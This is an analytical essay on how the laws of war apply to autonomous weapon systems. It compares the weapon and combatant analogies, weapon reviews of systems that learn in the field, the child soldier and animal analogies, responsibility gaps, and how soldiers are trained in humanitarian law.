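# Training, accountability and the combatant analogy for autonomous weapon systems

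## Autonomous weapons and the laws of war

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customary rules that limit how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. One part of this law deals with weapons, and another deals with combatants, the members of a party's armed forces, who have a right to fight and a duty to obey the laws of war. An autonomous weapon system fits neither part well because it is a manufactured object that selects and attacks targets, a task the law otherwise leaves to people. Some lawyers, officers and philosophers have therefore proposed the combatant analogy, which means judging or regulating the system as if it were a human fighter rather than a weapon.

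### Definitions and degrees of autonomy

States have been discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva but have no agreed definition of them (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The most common definition comes from a US Department of Defense directive issued in November 2012, which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". To engage a target is to attack it. The January 2023 version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps this definition, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted in a critical review of the directive. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should also include software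 that selects targets.

The US definition of an autonomous weapon system is based on two tasks, selecting targets and attacking them. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon system if a person must pick its targets. A system that attacks without a person's approval is autonomous, even if a person supervises it and can call off the attack.

Other proposed definitions of autonomy are much stricter or much broader. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in 2011 that an autonomous system must understand "higher level intent" and match a human being's grasp of the situation. No machine was close to this. The legal scholar Crootof (2015) pointed out in *The Killer Robots Are Here* that the British policy of not using autonomous weapon systems therefore had little practical effect. The philosopher Peter Asaro used a much broader definition, covering any automated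 system that can start a lethal attack without a specific, conscious human decision, which includes even the simplest landmine.

Crootof's own definition lies in between. She defines an autonomous weapon system as one "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets" based on "conclusions derived from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints". The words "capable of" guard against a common misreading of the US text, that a system stops being autonomous as soon as somebody supervises it. The clause about conclusions excludes weapons that simply react to a trigger. Crootof concedes that critics could call this line arbitrary, and any line based on complexity seems open to the same charge.

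The definition is part of a four-step scale that Crootof (2018) restates in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*. Inert weapons, such as stones and modern rifles, do nothing unless a person is operating them at that moment. Automated weapons may strike long after someone has put them in place, but they respond predictably to a preset trigger. A plain landmine explodes under enough pressure, whoever is standing on it. Semi-autonomous weapons can do some of the work of finding a target or steering to it, but a person must still select the target or release the attack. Most "fire and forget" guided missiles are semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon system does all of these tasks without a person. The Israeli Harpy, for example, flies over an area, identifies enemy radars by their emissions and destroys them.

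A landmine could move up this scale without any change to its explosive. If an algorithm worked out whether a child or a tank had tugged the tripwire before the mine could go off, the mine would have autonomous capabilities by Crootof's definition.

The border between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is harder to draw. The US directive classes missiles that lock on to a target after launch as semi-autonomous if a human operator has selected the target or group of targets and procedures make it likely that nothing else will enter the seeker's view. Mark Gubrud, a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, called this "a loophole The Terminator could walk through", since the directive doesn't limit how sophisticated the missile's sensors and software may be. Crootof proposes asking how specific the human choice was. She compares a robot vacuum cleaner, which can either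 clean a dirty patch where its owner puts it down or cover the whole room, using its sensors to work out its own route. By the same reasoning, an operator who picks out a particular tank has selected a target, but if the operator specifies only an area and a type of vehicle, the weapon selects the target.

The same weapon can also be semi-autonomous in one mode and autonomous in another. The Phalanx, a ship's gun used against incoming missiles and low-flying aircraft, tracks an approaching object, calculates from its course and speed whether it is a threat, and fires. It can run under Aegis, a US Navy combat system with four modes. In "semiautomatic" mode, a person controls the decision to fire. In "casualty" mode, which is meant for when the crew is out of action, the gun fires without them. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, does a very similar job but is semi-autonomous, because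 an operator has to approve each launch within seconds. Crootof suspects that such a quick approval is closer to a rubber stamp than to a decision.

By 2018, more than thirty states had air and missile defences with supervised autonomous modes. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have since used drones that select targets in flight, and these drones have killed soldiers and civilians (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*). The United States is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

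### The three rules on attack

Anyone who attacks, with any weapon, must obey the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. The main written source of these rules is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy tanks near a building site where civilians are operating excavators and bulldozers. The available weapon is an autonomous anti-tank system that finds armoured vehicles by radar and may mistake a large excavator for a tank. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, discusses a similar case.

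Distinction requires the commander to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct the attack only at military targets. The commander may therefore target the tanks but not the excavators or their drivers. The rule also protects enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. It forbids attacks with any weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military target, even if a particular shot happens to hit a tank.

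Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian harm that is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The commander has to weigh the likely deaths, injuries and damage on the building site against how much losing these particular tanks would hurt the enemy. The advantage is large if the tanks are about to break through the line, but if their crews have abandoned them, there is very little advantage to weigh against a driver's life.

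Precautions are the feasible steps that the commander must take to spare civilians. The commander must try to verify that the targets are military, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and, where several targets offer a similar advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least. In the example, this might mean waiting until the workers have gone home or using a different weapon. It might also mean setting the system to switch off after a certain time, a precaution that the US Department of Defense's manual on the law of war mentions for autonomous weapon systems.

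These rules do not make every civilian death unlawful. An international court that tried crimes from the Yugoslav wars asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. So if the system hits an excavator and kills the driver, the death alone does not settle whether anyone broke the law. Much depends on what the commander knew about the site and about how often the system confuses the two kinds of vehicle. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that a reliable system's mistakes are fairly predictable, so a commander can allow for them. This argument is persuasive for a munition that looks for one radar signature, but much less so for a system whose designers cannot fully foresee its responses.

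### The law of weapons and the law of combatants

The law of weapons applies before anyone has planned an attack and determines whether an object may be used in war at all. A weapon is unlawful if it causes unnecessary suffering, a prohibition that European powers first wrote down in the Saint Petersburg Declaration of 1868. It is also unlawful if nobody can aim it at a military target or control its effects. Weapons that would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment are probably unlawful too, and separate treaties ban particular weapons, such as chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to examine each new weapon against such rules before using it, a process called weapon review.

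Crootof calls these tests a low bar. The autonomous weapon systems in service when she wrote had passed them, in part because armed forces used them in predictable environments or kept a person involved in the decision.

States do not put recruits through weapon reviews, because only a soldier's conduct can be lawful or unlawful. The law of combatants starts from the fact that people observe, reflect and choose, and it tries to influence their choices through training and punishment. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require states to instruct their armed forces in the laws of war, in the hope that soldiers will internalise the rules and follow them even when unsupervised. Punishment is needed because training will fail with some soldiers. States must search for and try people who have allegedly committed grave breaches of the Conventions, and the prospect of a trial should deter others. Superiors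 can also face trial if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under their control.

The choice between these two bodies of law can determine whether a deployment is lawful. Under the principle of distinction, a weapon need only be capable of discriminate use, and a commander can use the anti-tank system discriminately by sending it into a desert where the only vehicles are tanks. A combatant, however, must be able to tell a soldier from a civilian wherever the fighting is. Crootof held in 2018 that no autonomous weapon system could do this, so on her account the desert deployment is lawful if the system counts as a weapon but unlawful if it counts as a combatant.

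*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* rejects the second half of that contrast. It argues that the rule is at its core about how people use weapons, and that a weapon's own ability to distinguish matters only for where and how a commander may deploy it. This reading of the treaty is sound, since Article 48 places the duty to distinguish on "the Parties to the conflict". The article adds that machines can already match a uniform and recognise a soldier who lays down arms and raises both hands.

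The combatant analogy is still tempting because an autonomous weapon system, unlike a rifle that jams or misfires, may pick a different target from the one its user intended. Crootof lists several reasons: parts of complex software can interact in ways that no programmer expected, one state's systems will meet those of allies and enemies, and a system that has learned from data may act for reasons that nobody can reconstruct. Soldiers are unpredictable too, and the laws of war deal with this through training and punishment.

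A soldier who murders a civilian can be put on trial. In a responsibility gap, by contrast, a wrongful harm has occurred and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. The gap is moral if nobody deserves blame, and criminal if no court could justly convict anyone. There can be a criminal gap without a moral one, because an officer might deserve blame for carelessness that falls short of a crime. The criminal gap arises because a war crime requires mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. Recklessness means acting despite knowing of a serious and unjustified risk. Crootof imagines a person who fields an autonomous weapon system that unexpectedly destroys a hospital. That person neither intended the result nor knew of a serious risk of it, and so has committed no war crime. The system had no state of mind that the law would recognise as guilty, and a court has no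 means of punishing it. The law would treat the destruction as an accident. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that some lawyers see no gap, because they think the operators who deploy a system remain responsible for whatever follows.

This raises two questions. Can training or punishment work on a machine, and if neither can, how far does the comparison with a soldier still hold? And who is responsible when a system that selects its own targets kills someone it should not have?

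## Combatants compared with weapons, child soldiers and animals

The word "combatant" has an exact legal meaning. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I defines a party's armed forces as all its organised forces, groups and units under a command that answers to that party for the conduct of its subordinates. These forces must have an "internal disciplinary system" that, among other things, enforces the laws of war. Their members, except medical personnel and chaplains, are combatants, who have "the right to participate directly in hostilities".

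In military terms, responsible command means that officers train, direct and discipline a unit so that it uses force only for lawful purposes. Without the right to participate in hostilities, killing is murder. A state that captures an enemy combatant must hold him as a prisoner of war, and may try him for war crimes but not for having fought. In exchange, opposing forces may attack a combatant even when he is asleep or retreating, until he surrenders or is too badly hurt to fight.

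Under Article 44, a soldier who breaks the laws of war remains a combatant, with a narrow exception for fighters who do not carry their arms openly when required to. Because status is separate from conduct, a machine could not become a combatant simply by behaving better than soldiers do.

No machine meets the definition of a combatant today. The Third Geneva Convention reserves prisoner-of-war status for "persons", and Crootof takes the Conventions to presume that only human beings can belong to armed forces. A machine also cannot be disciplined. States could change part of this by giving machines legal personality. Some already prosecute corporations, and Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, accepts that machines might one day become legal persons too. But legal personality would not make a machine a combatant, just as a company's ability to own property and pay fines does not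 entitle it to prisoner-of-war status.

### Three versions of the combatant analogy

Writers who compare an autonomous weapon system with a soldier may be claiming that it has a combatant's legal status, that it should perform as well as a combatant, or that people will in practice treat it as one. These claims need separate arguments.

Few people defend the claim that autonomous systems have the legal status of combatants. Hin-Yan Liu's 2012 article on how to categorise autonomous and remote weapons goes part of the way. Spadaro cites it for the view that autonomous systems lie somewhere between weapons and combatants. An intermediate category would need its own rules, because the existing ones cannot be neatly divided to fit it. It is hard to see what a combatant's right to fight could mean for an entity that has no duties and cannot stand trial.

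Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) make a more practical claim about performance in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They judge a combatant by how well it performs under the laws of war, and wrote that it makes little difference whether it is a person or a thing. Soldiers panic, take revenge and misjudge what they see. When Human Rights Watch objected that machines lack empathy, they replied that much of the law exists to restrain soldiers' emotions, above all fear and anger. They also expect people who have learned to trust self-driving cars to demand similar technology in war if it reduces the harm. Their argument uses the soldier only as a benchmark, so it doesn't require a machine to have rights or a mind.

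The human soldier may be the wrong benchmark, however. Anderson had raised this problem himself six years earlier, as the political scientist Charli Carpenter reported in *Robot Soldiers v. Autonomous Weapons* (2008) on the blog Duck of Minerva. Armies let soldiers give some weight to their own survival, even when this increases the danger to civilians, but a robot has no life to lose. If it fires at an ambiguous figure in a doorway to protect itself, it may be doing no worse than a frightened soldier. But its commander could reasonably have required it to wait, so on this point the standard for soldiers is too low for a machine.

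The claim about how people will treat such systems comes from *The Combatant's Stance*, by the criminal lawyer Ohlin (2016). Ohlin builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the practical way to predict a chess computer is to assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, without having to decide whether it really wants anything. Ohlin combines this with Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. In Ohlin's "Turing Test for Combatancy", the judge is an enemy soldier who observes what the machine does on the battlefield. The machine passes if the soldier can make sense of it only by ascribing beliefs and aims to it, for example that it is trying to outflank him, or that it is holding its fire because it has mistaken his position for a hospital. The soldier can then destroy it,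 avoid it, or surrender and hope that it spares him, as he could with a human enemy.

Ohlin argues that even if the soldier simply blows the machine up, this involves a good deal of interpretation. The soldier has assumed that the machine belongs to the enemy, that it would destroy him if it could, that its movements are evasive, and that its loss would help his side.

Ohlin uses "combatant" in the everyday sense of a soldier in combat, and he holds that the stance settles neither the machine's moral status nor the liability of the commander who deployed it. To show that the laws of war do not depend on the guilt of individual fighters, he imagines an army made up entirely of young children. The International Criminal Court could not try them, but the laws of war would still govern the conflict. The example shows that combatants need not be punishable, but it leaves open whether they must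 be persons, since children are persons.

Spadaro reports Ilse Verdiesen's finding that military and civilian staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence tended to attribute more agency to an autonomous weapon system than to a drone with a human operator. This perception has no legal effect, as Spadaro points out, but it could affect how far staff trust a system and whom they blame when it fails.

The combatant's stance works poorly as a test because people adopt something like it very easily. A pilot with a heat-seeking missile behind him reasons that it "wants" the hottest object in the sky, and releases flares, but nobody concludes that the missile is a combatant. Ohlin could reply that the pilot can instead think about the seeker's physics, whereas a soldier who faces a sophisticated system has no such alternative. That is true of enemy soldiers, who cannot inspect the software, but the side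 that built the system often can, at least in part. Whether an observer needs the stance therefore depends on how much the observer knows about the machine, as well as on the machine itself.

### How the choice of analogy decides a case

Lawyers argue over whether an autonomous system is a weapon or a combatant because the classification can decide a case. In Crootof's desert example, deploying an anti-tank system that cannot recognise civilians is lawful if the system is classed as a weapon but unlawful if it is classed as a combatant.

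Ten years earlier, Carpenter had reached the opposite conclusion, that the law is stricter with weapons than with soldiers. In her account, the designers of a weapon have to show that it can discriminate and that its users can control its effects, while soldiers need only try to discriminate. Soldiers make mistakes, and their commanders cannot fully control them in the field, yet no one proposes to prohibit soldiers for that reason. If the law regarded robots as soldiers, their designers would probably have to show only that the robots were likely to do better than people.

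The two accounts are compatible, because Crootof asks where a fighter must be able to tell civilians from soldiers, and Carpenter asks how often the fighter may get it wrong. A machine that made one mistake in a thousand in the desert but could not tell them apart in a town would meet Carpenter's standard for a soldier but not Crootof's. Anyone who proposes to hold a machine to "the standard of a combatant" therefore has to specify both the range of situations and the acceptable rate of error.

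Both sides in the debate about banning autonomous weapon systems use whichever comparison suits their point. According to Crootof, supporters of a ban treat the systems as combatants when they argue that "killer robots" cannot obey the rules on attack, answer for crimes or show mercy, and as weapons when they argue that states can ban them, as states banned blinding lasers. Opponents of a ban treat the systems as weapons when they say that a commander can use them lawfully, and as combatants when they say that a machine will be more humane than a soldier because it does not get tired, hungry or vengeful. Crootof found that she had done the same in her earlier work. In Just Security's *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal*, a shorter version of her argument, she attributes the habit to the poor fit of both analogies rather than to bad faith.

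Changing analogies is sometimes reasonable. Crootof gives the example of a self-driving truck, which is sensibly treated as a "vehicle" under speed limits and perhaps as a "driver" when a court decides who pays for a collision. A supporter of a ban can likewise, without contradiction, call an autonomous system a weapon, argue that it does a soldier's job badly, and conclude that states should prohibit it.

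The argument goes wrong if it treats a bad use of a weapon as a defect in the weapon itself. Schmitt (2013), a specialist in the laws of war, made this criticism of *Losing Humanity*, the 2012 report in which Human Rights Watch called for a ban. The law bans some weapons outright and restricts how others may be used, but using a lawful weapon unlawfully does not make the weapon itself illegal. A machine that cannot recognise a surrendering soldier should never be sent where soldiers may surrender, but that inability does not make it illegal on a ship, where it shoots at missiles. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* adds that critics define autonomous weapon systems too broadly, which makes it easier to apply an objection from one setting to another.

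### The case for calling it a weapon

The simplest position is that no analogy is necessary because an autonomous weapon system is literally a weapon. Sassòli (2014) gave the classic statement of this position in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*. In a passage that Spadaro quotes, he wrote that human beings and weapon systems differ in kind, not in degree, because people are subjects of the law and weapons are objects. Only subjects have duties, so a machine would not acquire them by becoming more capable. Sassòli had more than simple devices in mind, since he opened his article by defining autonomous weapons as systems that can "learn or adapt" their functioning as circumstances change.

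Tim McFarland, whose 2020 book on the subject Spadaro finds convincing, looked for a physical or functional property that would legally distinguish autonomous weapon systems from other weapons, and found none. In his account, controlling a machine means shaping its behaviour to achieve a goal a person has set. A rifleman does this by aiming, and an armed force using an autonomous system does it through design, testing, rules of engagement and the choice of mission. Autonomy changes when and how people exercise control, but they are still controlling an object.

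Governments have mostly classed autonomous weapon systems as weapons rather than combatants. The US Department of Defense's manual on the law of war states that the rules on attack impose obligations on persons and not on weapons, since an inanimate object could not assume an obligation. In 2019 the UN group of governmental experts that discusses these systems in Geneva included in its guiding principles a warning not to anthropomorphise them, or treat them as if they were people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) favours much tighter limits than most military powers do, but it also classes the systems as weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

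The law still places strict duties on the user when an autonomous system is classed as a weapon. The person who activates the system does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. The ICRC concludes that this person must make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the system is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. A commander can do this only if the mission is narrow. Current practice is fairly close to that. Armed forces typically use autonomous systems against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. Many systems are fixed in place, and almost all have a supervising operator who can intervene. The ICRC warns that these limits are loosening.

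This is the right starting point, at least in law, because it identifies who has the duties and prevents a commander from passing them to a machine. But people can perform those duties only if someone can find out beforehand how the weapon will behave.

### Weapon reviews and learning in the field

Weapon reviews are supposed to provide that knowledge. For a rifle or a shell, a lawyer can examine the design, the test results and the intended use, and the approval holds for every copy. An autonomous weapon system's behaviour depends partly on its surroundings, so Crootof argues that a state must test it in many simulated and real situations and approve it only for situations sufficiently similar to those. In 2016, a US defence advisory board recommended that engineers run thousands of simulated cases, measure performance statistically against a standard, and then use physical trials to check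 that the simulation is accurate in the extreme cases. This should work for a system in outer space, where conditions vary little, but it is much harder for a ground vehicle that an army might send to both deserts and cities.

In-field learning creates a further difficulty because the software keeps changing after deployment in response to what it encounters. Many other systems learn from data during development and then stay fixed, so a reviewer can examine the finished product. Suppose reviewers approve an anti-tank system in March. Over the following weeks it learns that vehicles moving in columns at night are usually armoured, and it begins to give this more weight than the radar signature. In June the system, which has changed since the reviewers examined it, attacks an aid convoy. Reviews depend on someone noticing any significant change to a weapon and examining it before the weapon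 returns to use, and Crootof knows of no precedent for reviewing a weapon that changes by itself.

She lists several possible remedies. Armed forces could keep deployments short, bring systems back at regular intervals for evaluation and a reset, or forbid in-field learning altogether, at least for selecting and attacking targets. The ICRC takes the stricter position that if learning after activation prevents the user from understanding or predicting what a system will do, the user lacks control over its effects. The system may then be indiscriminate by nature, in which case existing law already forbids it.

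A ban on in-field learning for targeting seems the cleanest of these remedies, because the system that fights is then the one the reviewers examined. The ban has a military disadvantage, because an enemy who discovers a decoy that works can keep using it until engineers have updated the software and lawyers have approved the update. Soldiers also learn in the field, and armies don't recertify them each time. Armies accept this because they assume that soldiers have common sense and will remember their training, and because they can punish those who don't. This makes the comparison with a combatant attractive again, although Crootof doubts that either training or punishment can be applied to machines.

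The review system has older weaknesses unrelated to autonomy. Most states do not publicly acknowledge carrying out reviews. Critics call many reviews perfunctory, and say that states can avoid one by presenting a new weapon as a small modification of an old one. Changes to the American B61 nuclear bomb caused a dispute of this kind. The debate on autonomous weapons may have helped a little, since six states, including Russia and the United States, have outlined their review procedures during it. The modification loophole is the serious problem for in-field learning, because a state that may decide for itself that a change is minor can decide the same about everything its machines learn.

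### Child soldiers

A child soldier, like an autonomous weapon system, can act independently and unpredictably, and may be incapable of a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to recruit children under fifteen or to use them to take an active part in fighting. A later protocol to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child raises the minimum age to eighteen for direct participation in hostilities and for compulsory recruitment.

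War crimes require a willful act, and a child soldier below a certain stage of development may not understand what he is doing well enough to act willfully. International law sets no general minimum age of criminal responsibility. National minimum ages range from seven to sixteen, while the International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction over people who were under eighteen at the time of the crime. In 2002, the chief prosecutor of the Special Court for Sierra Leone announced that he would not indict people for what they had done as children and would pursue the adults who had recruited and commanded them.

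Crootof concludes that child soldiers create no accountability gap. Using them is itself a crime, so there is always an adult to convict, and she thinks this adult should also be liable for the children's unlawful acts. Liability for those acts does not follow automatically from guilt for using children. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting and using children, but the judgment did not make him guilty of whatever those children did to other people. A court can therefore convict an adult of using child soldiers without anyone being held responsible for a particular massacre.

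Crootof rejects the comparison with child soldiers as a model for regulation because the prohibition exists to protect children from the horrors of war and from exploitation, and machines need no such protection. She is right about the reason for the rule, but its structure could still be useful. Under the rule, deploying a child soldier is itself the wrongful act, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that the commander foresaw any particular killing. States could write a similar rule for a class of autonomous weapon systems whose behaviour nobody can predict, and justify it by the need to protect the people those systems might hit. Crootof thought in 2018 that states were unlikely to agree to a ban on autonomous weapon systems, but that is a political objection and does not undermine the comparison.

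Radhika Coomaraswamy, then the UN's special representative for children and armed conflict, pointed out that if courts never prosecute minors, commanders have a reason to give them the dirtiest orders. Several critics of autonomous weapons similarly fear that a commander who knows no one will be convicted may send a machine where he would not send a platoon.

### Animals

Armies have used many animals, including horses, elephants, dogs, pigeons and dolphins, and have given medals to some of them. In February 2014 the Taliban announced that they had captured a British military dog, and a spokesman said it was not being mistreated. The dog was not legally a prisoner of war, because animals have no formal status under the laws of war. Crootof found only one provision in law-of-war treaties that mentions animals in armed conflict, a ban on booby-traps attached to animals or their carcasses.

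The Soviet anti-tank dogs of the Second World War are the most instructive case. Their trainers taught them to carry explosives under German tanks, and some succeeded. But the trainers had practised with Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, while German tanks ran on petrol. On the battlefield, dogs followed the familiar smell to Soviet tanks. Engineers who build learning systems know this kind of failure well. The dogs had learned to rely on a feature that their trainers had overlooked, and that feature differed between the training tanks and the real targets.

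Crootof concedes in a post for Just Security that animals "may be the best analogy". Animals act on their own, training can modify their behavior, and they can neither understand the laws of war nor commit a crime. Armies deal with the animals' unpredictability by training them at length and using them for limited tasks. Heather Roff and David Danks draw on this practice when they discuss whether military units should include "liaisons" for autonomous weapon systems, specialists who would know a particular system as a handler knows a dog.

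She objects that there is almost no law of animal combatants to borrow. She finds it unclear who would be responsible if a dog carried its explosive under a school bus. Medieval courts might have tried the dog. Historians have found more than two hundred well-recorded animal trials in western Europe between the ninth and the nineteenth centuries. In a 1522 case, an advocate for rats that had eaten a barley crop successfully defended their absence from court by arguing that they had not received proper notice. The scholar Karsten Nowrot suggests that today the animal's human handlers would be responsible.

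Nowrot's suggestion fits the general law better than Crootof allows. Although there are no special rules for animals, armies are not free to use them however they like. A person who sends out a dog with a mine on its back is carrying out an attack, and must observe distinction, proportionality and precautions like any other attacker. If the dog cannot tell a tank from a bus, the handler may not release it near buses. Whether a court would convict the handler of a crime after an unforeseeable accident is a separate question, which raises the same difficulty for animals and machines. Although there is little practice to go on, the case of animals suggests that the law can treat something that perceives, learns and acts by itself as a means of warfare, and place every duty on the people around it.

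### Whether soldiers consent only to moral agents

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that an officer who sends an autonomous weapon system against enemy soldiers wrongs them, even if the system attacks only lawful targets and makes no mistakes. Their argument rests on the moral equality of combatants, the traditional doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war are equally permitted to fight and equally liable to be attacked, whichever side has the better cause.

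In their account, the permission comes from an implicit exchange. Everyone has a duty to support just institutions, both at home and in other countries, including armies that defend their people. A soldier meets this duty in war by giving up his right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who serve a basically just state and obey military rules, and they give up the same right in return. Volunteers, they argue, can be understood to have accepted these terms when they enlisted.

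However, the soldier has given up this right only to certain people. A permission is a freedom to decide whether to act, and only someone who can bear duties can hold one. Bearing duties requires understanding moral reasons, above all what a life is worth to the person living it. People gain that understanding from knowing that they will die and from caring about projects of their own. Skerker and colleagues hold that a machine can follow rules about killing but cannot grasp them as moral rules. The officer cannot lend the machine his own permission either, just as a client who lets her accountant see her financial papers has not agreed that he may send them to another firm. Because holding the permission depends on moral capacity rather than on being human, an army of trained dogs or of children would wrong its enemies in the same way.

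The obvious reply is that a simple machine is only a tool, so the officer does the killing, while a machine sophisticated enough to obey the laws of war must understand moral reasons, so soldiers can give up their right to it after all. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple machines but deny that good behaviour proves moral understanding. Soldiers violate the rules through bad moral judgment, but also through mistakes of fact, such as taking a camera for a gun, and failures of execution, such as reacting too slowly. A machine might outperform soldiers by avoiding the factual and practical errors without having any moral judgment.

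This answers the dilemma as stated, but if the sophisticated machine has no moral understanding, it is in that respect exactly like the simple one. It is then unclear why better sensors and software should turn a tool into someone to whom an officer has "outsourced" a killing. The proposed answer is that the machine, not the officer, targets the victim. Consider an officer who activates a system against any tank in a particular valley between noon and two o'clock. He has chosen the enemy, the place and the time, much like a gunner who shells a trench without knowing who is in it, so he seems to be using his own permission. If he instead orders a system to find and kill enemy fighters anywhere in a city for a month, he has decided so little about any particular death that "outsourcing" is a fair description. The objection therefore applies only to some missions, depending on how specific the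 human choice was.

Another difficulty is that the exchange is hypothetical, so its terms depend on what soldiers would have reason to accept. The argument justifies the other terms by their benefits to soldiers on both sides. If a machine recognised surrender more reliably than frightened infantrymen do, many soldiers might prefer to face it. They might also find the prospect so degrading that they would refuse, but this would have to be shown, and it does not follow from the definition of a permission. Skerker and colleagues want to explain why many people recoil from the idea of death by robot, and they leave open whether the weapons' benefits could outweigh the wrong. One of the three admits that he does not find such a death worse than death at the hands of a terrorist.

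### Whether every analogy fails

Crootof concludes that all four comparisons fail and that states need new law. The weapon analogy understates the system's capacity for independent action. The combatant, child soldier and animal analogies overstate it, because engineers can rewrite a machine's software, an operator can switch it to a mode that requires approval, and a hacker can take it over completely, none of which is possible with a soldier, a child or a dog.

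She also thinks the analogies limit the imagination, since each suggests a single body. An autonomous weapon system might be a swarm, such as the one in the US Navy's LOCUST programme, which could launch up to thirty small drones that communicate with one another. It might also be a network of sensors and vehicles in which no single part counts as an autonomous weapon, or a piece of malware that copies itself between computers. Her shorter article proposes a new treaty on "unconventional warfighters", outside the forum where states have discussed these systems as conventional weapons.

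There is a good case for additional rules, because no accepted standard exists for reviewing a weapon that learns in the field and nobody has settled how much human involvement an attack requires. But it does not follow that all four analogies fail. An analogy can be wrong about one question and right about another, as Crootof's truck shows, and she accepts that existing weapons law will govern most uses of today's systems. Her point about rewriting and switching modes favours the weapon classification, because people do these things to equipment. The network of harmless parts is a problem for a reviewer who looks at one component at a time, but Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", which is broad enough to include the combination.

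More importantly, people who call an autonomous weapon system a weapon mean it literally, whereas "child soldier" is an analogy. The objection must then be that weapons law is incomplete, and states have filled gaps in that law before by adding rules. They did so for landmines, which also strike without a further human decision. The ICRC recounts that states began with restrictions and precautions and later adopted a full prohibition on anti-personnel mines. They did not have to reclassify mines as something other than weapons. The gap in criminal responsibility is harder to close by adding to weapons law, because it concerns what a prosecutor must prove about the people who built or used the system, and a new legal category for the machine would not change that.

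## How soldiers are trained to obey the laws of war

All four Geneva Conventions require states to instruct their troops in the conventions' rules, in peacetime as well as in war. Article 83 of Additional Protocol I extends this duty to the Protocol itself. Article 87 requires commanders to make sure, as far as their level of responsibility allows, that their troops know their obligations. Commanders must also prevent breaches, report any that occur and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings.

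The United States, whose army is the source of much of the research on soldiers' training, has never ratified the Protocol. The Conventions still bind it, and so does customary law, which arises from the general practice of states. Rule 142 in Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*, an annex to an ICRC study, requires the parties to any armed conflict, including a civil war, to instruct their forces in the laws of war.

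None of these provisions sets training hours, a teaching method or a test that soldiers must pass. An older U.S. Army training regulation gives an idea of the minimum: every recruit learned a short list called "The Soldier's Rules" during initial training. The first two rules were that soldiers fight only enemy combatants, and that they do not harm enemies who surrender, but disarm them and hand them over to a superior. Units then gave further instruction suited to their missions.

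### Responsible command

In *Autonomous weapons systems*, Corn (2016), a law professor and former US Army officer, calls the soldier an autonomous weapon system because he must judge for himself when to fire his rifle. Training cannot reproduce every situation he will meet, so no army can be certain that he will obey the law. According to Corn, deploying him is still lawful because of a presumption that he will use his judgement within the limits set by responsible command.

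Initial training teaches recruits to obey orders, including orders to hold fire when their instinct is to shoot, and to use their own judgement in support of the commander's aims. Their unit commander then continues the training, sets limits through orders, and is supposed to create a culture that values restraint as well as aggression. Commanders have a reason to do this because they can be held criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes.

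In an interview for *The Roots of Restraint in War*, a 2018 ICRC study by Terry and McQuinn, the military analyst David Kilcullen said that a unit's leader should repeat the rules as soon as possible after a death or injury, and that a debriefing by an army psychologist does not have the same effect. A patrol that loses a man to a roadside bomb in the morning, for instance, may have to search a village that afternoon. The soldiers may have last heard a lecture on the Geneva Conventions a year ago, but their lieutenant can talk to them before they set out.

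Corn considers a replacement soldier who goes straight from basic training into combat. The commander has to rely almost entirely on what others have taught him, but even this soldier begins to absorb the unit's habits on the day he arrives. Corn sees no comparable way for a field commander to influence a machine.

His account explains why the law accepts soldiers as they are, but it relies on a "high probability" of lawful conduct that he does not quantify.

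### What instruction adds to common sense

The Soldier's Rules can be short because recruits already know a great deal. The rule about surrender does not list the ways people surrender, but a soldier who sees a man waving a white shirt from a window can work out that he is surrendering, even if no instructor mentioned that example.

Most recruits also arrive with suitable moral beliefs. *The roots of behaviour in war*, a 2004 study for the ICRC by Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, drew on a survey of some 15,000 civilians and combatants in 15 war zones. People from both religious and secular cultures accepted that war has limits and that civilians must not be attacked indiscriminately. They agreed less on more specific questions, such as whether fighters may attack civilians who help the enemy.

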